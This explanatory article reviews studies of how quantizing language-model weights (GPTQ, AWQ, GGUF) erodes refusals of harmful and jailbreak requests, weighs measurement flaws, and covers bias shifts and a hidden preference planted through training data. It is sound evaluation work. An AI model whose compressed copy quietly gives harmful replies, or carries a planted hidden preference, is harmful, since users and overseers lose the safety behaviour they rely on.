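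One unusually large weight makes the rounding worse for its whole group. If the largest weight were 8.0 instead of 0.8, the rounded values would be 0.58 apart and 0.234 would become zero. With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but each group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" copy of the 7-billion-weight model takes about 3.9 GB. Each extra bit used to store a weight roughly halves the distance between rounded values and the typical error.

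### Four ways to choose the values

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, applies the formula to each weight separately. It is fast and needs only the weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that it works well at 8 bits but loses accuracy at lower widths. Each error is small, but the errors can add up because a model sums the products of thousands of weights and inputs.

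GPTQ is designed to preserve these sums instead of the individual weights. It runs sample text through the model, records each layer's inputs *X*, and looks for rounded weights *Ŵ* that minimise ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖², the squared error in the layer's results. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. Suppose a layer computes 0.234*a* + 0.338*b*, and *a* and *b* are always equal in the sample text. The correct total weight is 0.572, but rounding each weight separately to one decimal place gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.2, add the missing 0.034 to the second, and round the resulting 0.372 to 0.4. This gives a total of 0.6 and reduces the error from 0.072 to 0.028. Frantar and colleagues could process a model of 175 billion weights this way in about four hours on one graphics processor.

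Activation-aware weight quantization, or AWQ, is based on the observation in *AWQ* (2023) that some weights matter much more than others. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) puts the share of important weights at about 1%. *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains that AWQ also uses sample text, in this case to find the channels that carry unusually large numbers, where a small error in a weight has a large effect. AWQ multiplies the weights in these channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, so the two changes cancel out. For example, a weight of 0.234 would normally round to 0.2, an error of 0.034. With a factor of 2, it becomes 0.468 and rounds to 0.5, which counts as 0.25, an error of 0.016. This works as long as the enlarged weights do not widen the range of values in their group.

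GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its older variants use blocks of 32 weights, each with one scale and sometimes an offset. The newer "K" variants divide super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and quantize many of the scales too, which leaves room for more scales. In Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight and the M means medium-sized. The true average is between 4.5 and 5 bits, partly because some variants give more bits to some parts of the model. Kurt's conversions needed no sample text. On Llama 3.1 8B, his three 3-bit versions shrank the file by 73% to 77% and lowered the average score on five tests of ability from 69.5 to between 65.5 and 68.8.

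None of these methods is designed to protect refusals, although later ones are. GPTQ and AWQ preserve what the model computes on their sample text. If that text contains no harmful requests, any protection of refusals is a side effect.

### Kadadekar's comparison

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were two versions of Llama 3.2, two of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, and they ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Six combinations served as baselines, and for the two 7B models the baseline was already an 8-bit copy. The other 45 were quantized copies: 34 in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2, and 11 in 4-bit formats, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ.

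Every version received the same 735 prompts to test quality, including summarization, question answering, coding and creative writing tasks. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Another 468 prompts tested safety. Of these, 100 were direct harmful requests, 120 came from a test of jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a refusal), and the rest tested truthfulness and social bias. The temperature was zero throughout.

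Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality is at most 2 points below the baseline but its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Nine builds met this definition. The 2-bit Mistral narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Build | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
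| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine hidden dangers are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The refusal rates of the other four, all Qwen models, also fell by 14 to 48 points, but so did their quality, so a quality check might have caught them. No GGUF build with 4 or more bits was a hidden danger. For Llama 3.2 1B, the 4-bit GGUF copy refused 90.5% of the harmful requests and the AWQ copy refused 31.8%, although the two files differ by less than one bit per weight.

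### How the refusals were counted

The refusal rates in the table come from software that looks for about 15 typical phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a project report on the same 51 combinations, also gives rates from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. For the four smaller models, the two methods gave these refusal rates for the original and the copy:

| Model and build | Phrases: original | Phrases: copy | Judge: original | Judge: copy |
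|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 93.6% | 31.8% | 100.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 93.6% | 25.5% | 100.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 76.4% | 53.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 76.4% | 55.5% | 100.0% | 78.2% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6% | 3.2% | 70.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ | 84.1% | 59.5% | 91.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | 84.1% | 36.4% | 91.8% | 62.3% |

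Every row still shows a substantial drop under the judge's scoring, but the largest is 44 points, not 68. Quantized copies often refuse in new words that are not on the list. For example, the most common opening of Llama 3.2 1B's refusals changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that" in the GPTQ copy.

The other four cases are weaker. According to the judge, refusals fell by only 3.6 points for the 3-bit Llama and 3.7 points for the 2-bit Qwen, well short of the required 10. For the Mistral baseline, the phrase list found refusals in 23.6% of replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%. Because the phrase list missed about three-quarters of the baseline's refusals, it is poor evidence that refusals fell by 12 or 16 points in the Mistral builds. So five of the nine cases hold under both methods, two do not, and the two Mistral builds are uncertain.

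Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies as a further check. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them, and he reports that none of the ten cases changed class. The unchanged classes are hard to reconcile with the small drops measured with Gemma for the GGUF builds, unless the classes still depended on the phrase list.

### A change of software

Another weakness of the experiment is that comparing an AWQ or GPTQ copy with its original meant changing both the weights and the software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files, including the full-precision baselines, in Ollama, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers. Banterhearts states that the prompts and templates were the same. But programs can still differ in how they mark the user's turn or add standing instructions, and a small model may refuse much less if its prompt is not laid out as it was in training.

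A difference in how the two programs present the prompt could affect both the refusal and quality scores, and two details make this worth checking. The first words of Phi-2's refusals changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify", which looks more like the continuation of a worksheet than a chat reply. Quality also rose sharply for some builds, though rounding should not make a model better. Banterhearts attributes the rise to compliance, because a model that stops refusing writes longer and more fluent replies, which score higher. But the quality tasks were ordinary ones, such as summaries and code, which the original model had little reason to refuse.

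Part of the drop may have nothing to do with rounding. Running the full-precision models in Transformers and counting their refusals would settle this, and Kadadekar could have done so, since he loaded them there to study their internal computations. Until someone does, his figures show only what happened to these eleven builds in this set-up.

### Why a pooled correlation misleads

If quality and refusals always fell together, a company could safely test only quality. The usual way to check is to compute a correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that is positive if two measures tend to rise and fall together. Across all the models, Banterhearts found a correlation of +0.12 between BERTScore and refusals. The results for individual models were very different:

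| Model | Correlation of quality and refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.61 |
| Phi-2 | −0.69 |

An invented example shows how pooling hides this. Suppose that three copies of model A lose 0, 5 and 10 points of quality and 0, 20 and 40 points of refusals. Three copies of model B lose the same refusals, but their quality rises by 0, 5 and 10 points. The correlation between quality and refusals is +1 for model A, −1 for model B, and zero for all six copies pooled. A quality check would reliably reveal lost refusals in model A, but in model B the most dangerous copy, which lost 40 points of refusals, has the highest quality score.

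In Kadadekar's data, all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had positive correlations for some models and negative ones for others. This is weak evidence, because each correlation rests on five to eight versions of one model. With eight versions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to stand out from chance, and only Qwen2.5 1.5B's does. Chance alone would also usually produce mixed signs, just as six coin tosses give both heads and tails 97% of the time. Kadadekar treats the individual builds as the decisive evidence. Whatever the correlation, one build with good quality and few refusals is enough to refute the rule that good quality guarantees safety.

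Other measures of quality have the same limitation. Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, argue that accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If an original model and its copy each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 60 correct answers in common. Perplexity, another common measure, shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights unchanged and quantized the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They tested eleven models with up to 72 billion weights and found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

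### Nine models at six temperatures

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, also from June 2026. They tested nine models from six families at full precision, as 8-bit GPTQ builds and as 4-bit AWQ builds, each at six temperatures from zero to one. This produced about 322,000 replies, or about 2,000 for each combination. Six judge models labelled the replies. The main measure was attack success, the share of attempts that got a harmful reply.

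For seven of the nine models, attack success was no higher with the 4-bit build than with the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature caused more trouble, mostly by making decisions less consistent. For vulnerable models, repeated attempts at the same prompt often led to different decisions, and the researchers' measure of this instability reached 53.0% at temperature one, while average attack success changed much less. Larsen found a similar contrast in full-precision models, where average compliance was lowest at temperature one, at 3.0%, but the labels were least stable. The average understates the risk when a user can retry a prompt. A prompt that succeeds 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

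Quantization and high temperature together usually raised attack success by no more than the sum of their separate effects. If quantization alone raised it by 5 points and high temperature alone by 3, the two together would typically have raised it by 8 points or less.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| | Kadadekar | Prasad and Pal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, up to 7.6 billion weights | Nine, from six families |
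| 4-bit builds | GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ | AWQ |
| 8-bit builds | GGUF | GPTQ |
| Temperature | Zero | Six settings from zero to one |
| Main safety measure | Refusals | Successful attacks |
| Labels | Phrase list, checked with judge models | Six judge models |

The experiments overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Prasad and Pal did not test 4-bit GPTQ builds, which account for four of Kadadekar's nine cases. The conflict is over AWQ, since all five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds refused less often.

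Prasad and Pal suggest that 4-bit copies are reasonable for strongly aligned models. But weak safety training in the original model cannot explain Kadadekar's results. According to the judge, Llama 3.2 1B refused every harmful request at full precision, yet it lost more refusals after quantization than any other model in the table of judge labels. Model size fits the results better, since by the phrase list the 1B model lost 62 to 68 points with AWQ and GPTQ, while the two 7B models lost 12 to 19. SmolLM3-3B is also small. However, size is not the whole explanation, because Phi-2 lost more than the smaller Qwen model.

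The measures also differ. A reply that neither refuses nor helps, such as a confused or evasive one, counts as a lost refusal for Kadadekar but not as a successful attack for Prasad and Pal. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, harmful replies rose by less than refusals fell. The difference in measures could account for a few points of the gap between the two studies, and perhaps more for very small models, whose replies are often useless. The phrase list exaggerated some of Kadadekar's drops, but the drops that remain when a judge scores the replies, between 16 and 44 points, are far larger than those Prasad and Pal found for most of their models.

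The way each copy was quantized is another possible cause. The weights that AWQ and GPTQ produce depend on the sample text and on settings such as the group size, so two AWQ copies of one model can differ. Kadadekar made his own copies with default settings and a group size of 128, and tested one copy per model and method.

The change of software fits the pattern best, so it is the first explanation to check. It affected all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, which lost refusals, and none of the GGUF builds, which mostly kept them down to 3 bits. A real weakness in AWQ and GPTQ would produce the same pattern, but then Prasad and Pal should have seen a greater loss of refusals with AWQ. Neither experiment shows what changes inside a model when its refusals shift. Kaya tested this by comparing rounding with other disturbances of the same size.

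### Sixty-six variants and human labels

An earlier audit also contradicts the idea that AWQ is especially dangerous. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four sets of safety questions. Their own set had 1,067 questions, and people labelled 4,268 of the answers, or four per question. These human labels can cover only a small part of the 66 variants, but they avoid the problems of phrase lists and judge models.

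Every type of quantization method could make a model less safe. No method was best for all models, tests and bit widths. AWQ was among the best at 4 bits, although Kadadekar found it among the worst at that width. Other methods did better than AWQ at 2 bits.

The audit also covered two methods that combine rounding with further training. One of them, QLoRA, trains a small set of additional weights on top of a 4-bit model. Copies made with these methods were less safe than copies that were only rounded. The extra training may have contributed as much as the rounding, since a model can stop refusing after training on examples that contain no refusals. The result does not necessarily apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which learned to refuse while using rounded weights.

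### Testing a particular build

Kadadekar recommends testing quality and safety in parallel, instead of testing safety only when quality looks suspicious. He also offers a shortcut, a score based on how much the wording and length of refusals change. It flagged all ten of his cases and left 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group. But he chose its thresholds on the same builds, so it might do worse on others. It also requires both versions' replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can have a judge count the refusals instead.

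The appliance company could do this for the copy it plans to use. It should run the original and the copy in the same program, with the same template and temperature, and have a person read some of the replies from each. The number of prompts depends on the size of the drop that the company wants to notice. If the refusal rate is *p*₁ for the original and *p*₂ for the copy, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

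*n* = 7.84 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts for each version. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 prompts, close to the number Kadadekar used, but a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces these numbers somewhat, because the company can then compare the replies one by one. A test with 100 prompts would probably catch a collapse like that of Llama 3.2 1B and miss a loss of a few points, which on a busy website could still mean many more harmful replies.

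## Three small chat models and the source of the shift

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes nearly all of them slightly. If refusals change afterwards, the cause could be the size of the errors, since any errors that large might affect refusal in the same way, or their pattern, meaning which weights went up and which went down. Kaya tested which it was in November 2026 by giving models artificial errors as large as the real ones.

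The answer affects how well a safety test of one 4-bit copy predicts the behavior of other 4-bit copies of the same model. The test would be a good guide if only the size of the disturbance mattered, but if its pattern matters, a copy made by another method could behave differently with the same number of bits. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) had already compared the effects of quantization and artificial disturbances on general performance. According to Kaya, the effects were similar in some model families and different in others.

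### The design

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya made the main 4-bit copies with plain round-to-nearest quantization in groups of 64 weights. Each copy answered the same prompts as its 16-bit original at temperature zero, and a judge model labelled each reply by whether it did what the request asked.

In the forced-start test, the software supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and the model continued from there, which shows how easily a refusal can be overcome. In the free-start test, the model began its own reply to harmful requests worded to get around refusals.

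Because the prompts are the same, the results can be compared one by one. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the original gave a harmful reply, *c* the number on which only the copy did, and *n* the number of all prompts. Then

shift = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

For Qwen2.5-3B in the forced-start test, *n* was 562, *b* was 33 and *c* was 68. The label flipped on 18.0% of the prompts, but the share of harmful replies rose by only 6.2 percentage points. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 68 to 33 would be rare.

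### Flipped labels and the 8-bit baseline

Kaya also needed to know how many labels flip when a model has hardly changed. Running the same original twice produced identical text for all 100 prompts checked, in both models tested this way. An 8-bit copy predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as its original, yet it worded most replies differently. These are the forced-start results, with a positive shift meaning more harmful replies:

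| Model | Identical replies, 8-bit | Flips, 8-bit | Shift, 8-bit | Flips, 4-bit | Shift, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts differs significantly from zero. In Llama's 4-bit copy, 104 labels flipped, 52 in each direction, so the net shift was zero.

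Kaya attributes the flips to near ties between tokens. At temperature zero, a tiny disturbance can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks, and the rest of the reply follows from a different word. Felicio (2026) examined such near ties in 19 models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Compression narrowed the gap between the two leading tokens about as often as it widened it.

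The flip rate depends on how many replies are near the line between harmful and harmless, while the shift in the harmful rate depends on whether a disturbance pushes more replies one way than the other. Suppose 60 of 562 replies are barely harmful and another 60 are barely harmless. If a disturbance pushes half of each group across the line, 60 labels flip but the number of harmful replies stays the same. If it instead pushes 15 replies across towards refusal and 45 towards compliance, 60 labels still flip, but the harmful rate rises by 5.3 points.

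Outside safety tests, too, quantization can change many individual answers while barely changing accuracy. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) gave 31,275 questions to a 27-billion-weight model that chooses answers from a fixed list. A 4-bit copy gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers changed from right to wrong and about 430 from wrong to right. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit rounding reversed 3.99% of the choices of a model that compares replies, but changed its accuracy by only 0.03 points.

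So if a quantized copy answers one harmful request that its original refused, this is not evidence that quantization made the model less safe. To judge that, a company needs to measure the overall shift and, ideally, compare it with the shift in an 8-bit copy.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit copy gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the prompts, up from 18.0%. The increase was much larger under the human labels, at 19.4 points. Kaya read 400 pairs of replies across the three models without knowing which build each reply came from. The 400 included every pair on which the judge's two labels differed, plus 50 random pairs per model on which they matched.

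The 19.4-point increase for Qwen2.5-3B is a rough estimate. Only about 4.4 points come from the pairs whose two replies the judge labeled differently, and the other 15 come from the 50 random pairs. Of these, 25 represent the 393 prompts on which the judge labeled neither reply harmful, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points. This explains the wide confidence interval, from 6.0 to 33.4. The evidence that the change is an increase is stronger. Among the pairs with different labels, Kaya found 34 in which only the copy's reply was harmful and nine in which only the original's was. Llama Guard, used as a second judge, also gave an increase, of 11.0 points.

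Llama-3.2-3B changed in the other direction, but only with a free start. The original complied with 45.0% of 400 harmful requests and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. The 8-bit copy's drop of 1.3 points was not significant. Kaya first saw a 14.5-point drop on 200 other prompts, then tested the effect on new ones. On the new prompts, Qwen3-4B's apparent increase shrank from 10.0 points to 3.8 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

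Llama's drop apparently came from the copy reacting more strongly to the style of the harmful requests, not from getting better at recognising harm. The copy also refused more harmless requests phrased in that style, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main tests.

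Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either main test. It may still have become slightly more compliant, since it complied with another set of harmful requests 3.8 points more often and refused the harmless requests in the suspicious style 8.6 points less often.

### Artificial errors of the same size

For the controls, Kaya took the rounding error *E* of each 4-bit copy and changed it in several ways. Suppose that the errors of two weights are +0.03 and −0.01. Reversed, they are −0.03 and +0.01. Shuffled, they are −0.01 and +0.03. The combined size, √(0.03² + 0.01²), is the same each time. Random noise replaces both errors with unrelated numbers scaled to the same size. Kaya added each artificial error to the 16-bit weights and repeated the test in which the model had shifted:

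| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Halved error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

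As a check on the method, adding the real error to the 16-bit weights approximately reproduced both shifts, so the 4-bit file format itself did not cause them.

If only size mattered, the reversed error would have shifted each model in the same direction as the real one. Instead both estimates changed sign. Neither is significantly different from zero, but both are clearly different from the real shift. The comparison also allows a rough division of each shift. With *S*(*E*) for the shift that an error causes, the part that changes sign with the error is

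[*S*(*E*) − *S*(−*E*)] / 2,

and the part that stays the same is

[*S*(*E*) + *S*(−*E*)] / 2.

These are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen, and −7.0 and −3.3 for Llama. Up to a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general response to disturbance.

Shuffling keeps the errors but assigns them to the wrong weights, and random noise replaces them. If the shift depended mainly on the size of the changes to the weights, these six builds would have shifted in the same direction as the real copy. On average they hardly shifted, by +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama.

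When the error was halved or doubled, the effect changed almost in proportion, by about 4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen and 7.2 for Llama.

A standard approximation accounts for all these results. For small errors, the change in a model's output is roughly

Σ *gᵢeᵢ*,

where *eᵢ* is the error in weight *i* and *gᵢ* is the influence of that weight on the output. Reversing the errors reverses the sum, and doubling them doubles it. Shuffling pairs each error with another weight's influence, so the sum can come out positive or negative and averages about zero.

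Some individual builds, however, shifted much more than the average. One shuffled build made Llama 7.3 points less compliant, and one build with random noise made it 6.5 points more compliant. Both changes are statistically significant. The standard deviation across Llama's six random builds is about 5 points, so a shift of −10.3 would be unusual for a random disturbance but not extraordinary. Kaya's controls show that the direction of a shift depends on the particular error, but six random builds per model are too few to determine whether rounding errors are more dangerous than other errors of the same size.

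The evidence is also clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions all reduced compliance, by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real shift. Something that shuffling preserves, such as the size of the errors in each group of weights, may have contributed, or the three versions may have been similar by chance.

### The same controls on a hidden preference

An independent experiment supports the view that the pattern of quantization errors matters. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained models named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. One 4-bit quantization method raised this probability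 to between 61% and 67%, and another lowered it to between 28% and 30%, although the two methods' errors differed in size by only about 4%. Shuffling one method's errors produced probabilities from 25% to 77%.

Refusal may be less sensitive than this, because safety training uses explicit examples. When Masud and Shefa trained the preference with texts that openly mentioned pandas, the two 4-bit methods hardly affected it, and rearranged errors moved it only between 36% and 58%. But those models had needed far less training, which could explain the difference just as well.

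*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a similar result for models that round their activations instead of their weights. Errors with the same sizes but random signs damaged text prediction only about 16% as much as real 4-bit rounding did.

### Bits and likelihood

An easily measured property that predicted the shifts would spare companies a safety test. Kaya compared the builds by bits per weight and by the loss of likelihood, which measures how much less probable a copy finds the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The loss is the average increase in −log *p* per token. A loss of 0.144 means that a typical token became about 13% less probable. The results for Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start were:

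| Build | Bits per weight | Loss of likelihood | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| Mixture of 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Round-to-nearest, 8 bits | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 |

The build with the fewest bits and the greatest loss did not shift, while the mixture with 6-bit weights shifted most. A Q4_K_M file, which also uses 5.00 bits per weight, showed no significant shift in either Qwen or Llama.

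Llama lost less likelihood at 4 bits than either Qwen model but had the largest shift. The build with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 in likelihood, probably too little for an ordinary quality check to detect, but was already 5.8 points less compliant.

These results also bear on the disagreement over AWQ. Kadadekar had found far fewer refusals in an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B, but a change of software between the original and the copy was a suspected cause. Kaya ran an AWQ copy of the same model in the same program as its original, and the copy complied only 1.0 point more often, which is not significant. This doesn't refute Kadadekar's result, because the prompts were different and two AWQ copies of one model can differ. Kaya also ran the originals in both programs used in the study and found no significant difference, a check that Kadadekar's comparison lacked.

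### The refusal direction

Another possible predictor is inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. With **a** for the activations at a chosen layer and token, the refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

**r** = mean of **a** over harmful instructions − mean of **a** over harmless instructions

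The projection **a** · **r** / |**r**| measures how far the model's state lies along this direction for a given prompt. A higher value should go with more refusals. Kaya measured it at the point where the model begins its reply.

The projection matched behaviour for only some builds, so a company that measured nothing else would have raised false alarms about some builds and missed others. The real error lowered Qwen's projection by 0.80 and raised Llama's by 0.13, which matches their behaviour, and the reversed error moved both the other way. But MXFP4 lowered Qwen's projection by 0.61 and one version with random noise lowered it by 0.66, and neither build became significantly more compliant. With a free start, the projection of Qwen's 4-bit copy fell by 1.42, although its behaviour did not shift. For Llama, the build with the doubled error had the largest drop in compliance, but its projection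 moved the wrong way.

Kadadekar tested whether quantization rotates the refusal direction itself by comparing the directions of originals and copies across 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions. The cosine between them was above 0.97 for every copy (1 means the same direction), and it did not distinguish the copies that had lost refusals from those that had not. Neither did changes in the model's confidence or in its first-token probabilities. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true in copies that still refused. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise found that the token position giving the best refusal direction often changed when researchers deleted weights, but not when they quantized them.

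A cosine of 0.97 is harder to interpret than it looks. Researchers estimate the direction from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates from the same unchanged model differ. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives their expected cosine as

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*,

where *n* is the number of prompts of each kind, *d* is the number of values in **a**, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single value. If κ is 196, the expected cosine is 0.98. In a small Qwen model, Varshney found a cosine of 0.965 between the original and a 4-bit copy, while estimates within the copy agreed at 0.980, so the direction had turned slightly. At 8 bits he detected no movement. A value above 0.97 could therefore mean a small turn or none, depending on the number of prompts.

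Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing a harmful request or an unanswerable one. Strengthening any of them made a model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Llama's 4-bit copy changed similarly on requests in the suspicious style, but not on plainly worded ones.

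### How far the results reach

Kaya's models are small, come from only two developers and shift in different directions, so the results do not predict how another model would shift. *QuantiBias* (2026) offers a reason why some behaviours would be more robust. If a model strongly prefers refusing to complying, a small quantization error cannot reverse the choice, whatever the error's pattern. This account is compatible with Kaya's, since the strength of the preference would determine how many replies can flip, and the pattern of the error would determine which way they flip. It would also fit Prasad and Pal's finding that most of their models were no less safe at 4 bits. Nobody has yet repeated Kaya's controls on a large model.

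The labels are another weakness. Kaya was the only annotator and read only replies from the forced-start test, so the evidence for Llama's drop comes from judge models. The main judge was itself a 4-bit Qwen model. Most replies also reached the 128-token limit, although both shifts remained when the limit was tripled for a sample of prompts.

No 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction, so 8 bits is the safer choice for a company with enough memory. If the appliance company needs the 4-bit version, it should repeat its safety test whenever it downloads another 4-bit copy of the same model.

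## Bias, reasoning and document reading after quantization

A quantized copy of a model may treat groups of people differently, make more mistakes in a long calculation or overlook a sentence in a document. A refusal test does not detect these changes, and average scores can hide them, just as they can hide changes in refusals.

### Fifty quantized models on thirteen bias tests

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made five quantized copies of each, four at 4 bits and one at 8 bits, and compared every answer with the original model's answer.

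In nine of the 13 datasets, the model chooses from fixed answers. One of these, BBQ, includes questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying text. An invented example is a text that mentions a young and an old employee, followed by the question of which one forgot a meeting. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. In the other four datasets, the model writes freely, and Llama Guard 3 labels the replies.

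For the fixed answers, the researchers measured how undecided the model was. With *p*ₖ for the relative probability of answer *k* out of *K*, the uncertainty is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*,

which is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if all answers are equally likely. Answers with *H* above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time after quantization, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time in most datasets. Overall, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. Near ties also explained many of the flipped labels in refusal tests.

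After quantization, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even where the total bias score did not change significantly. The 21% figure comes from a set of five-turn conversations labeled by Llama Guard. In a check on some of the free-text datasets, only 40% to 55% of the changes in Llama Guard's labels were real. The switching rates of 13% to 14% on BBQ and a word-association test are more reliable, because those tests have fixed answers that can be scored without a judge model.

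### An average that does not move

Suppose that an original model gives biased answers to 40 of 100 questions, half of them about older people and half about younger people. In the quantized copy, ten answers change in each direction:

| Questions about | Biased, original | Became unbiased | Became biased | Biased, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people (50) | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Younger people (50) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
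| Everyone (100) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The total is still 40, although 20 answers have changed. For older people, the share of biased answers has risen from 40% to 60%. If the changes had been spread evenly over both groups, neither would be worse off on average, so a high flip rate is not harmful in itself.

Quantization changed bias unevenly across social groups. Across the quantized copies of Qwen2.5 14B, biased responses on BBQ fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The largest changes in single copies were a fall of 14.1% and a rise of 18.6%. These two figures come from different models, although the paper describes them as a gap of up to 33 points within one model. They are also the extremes of many comparisons, so chance probably contributed.

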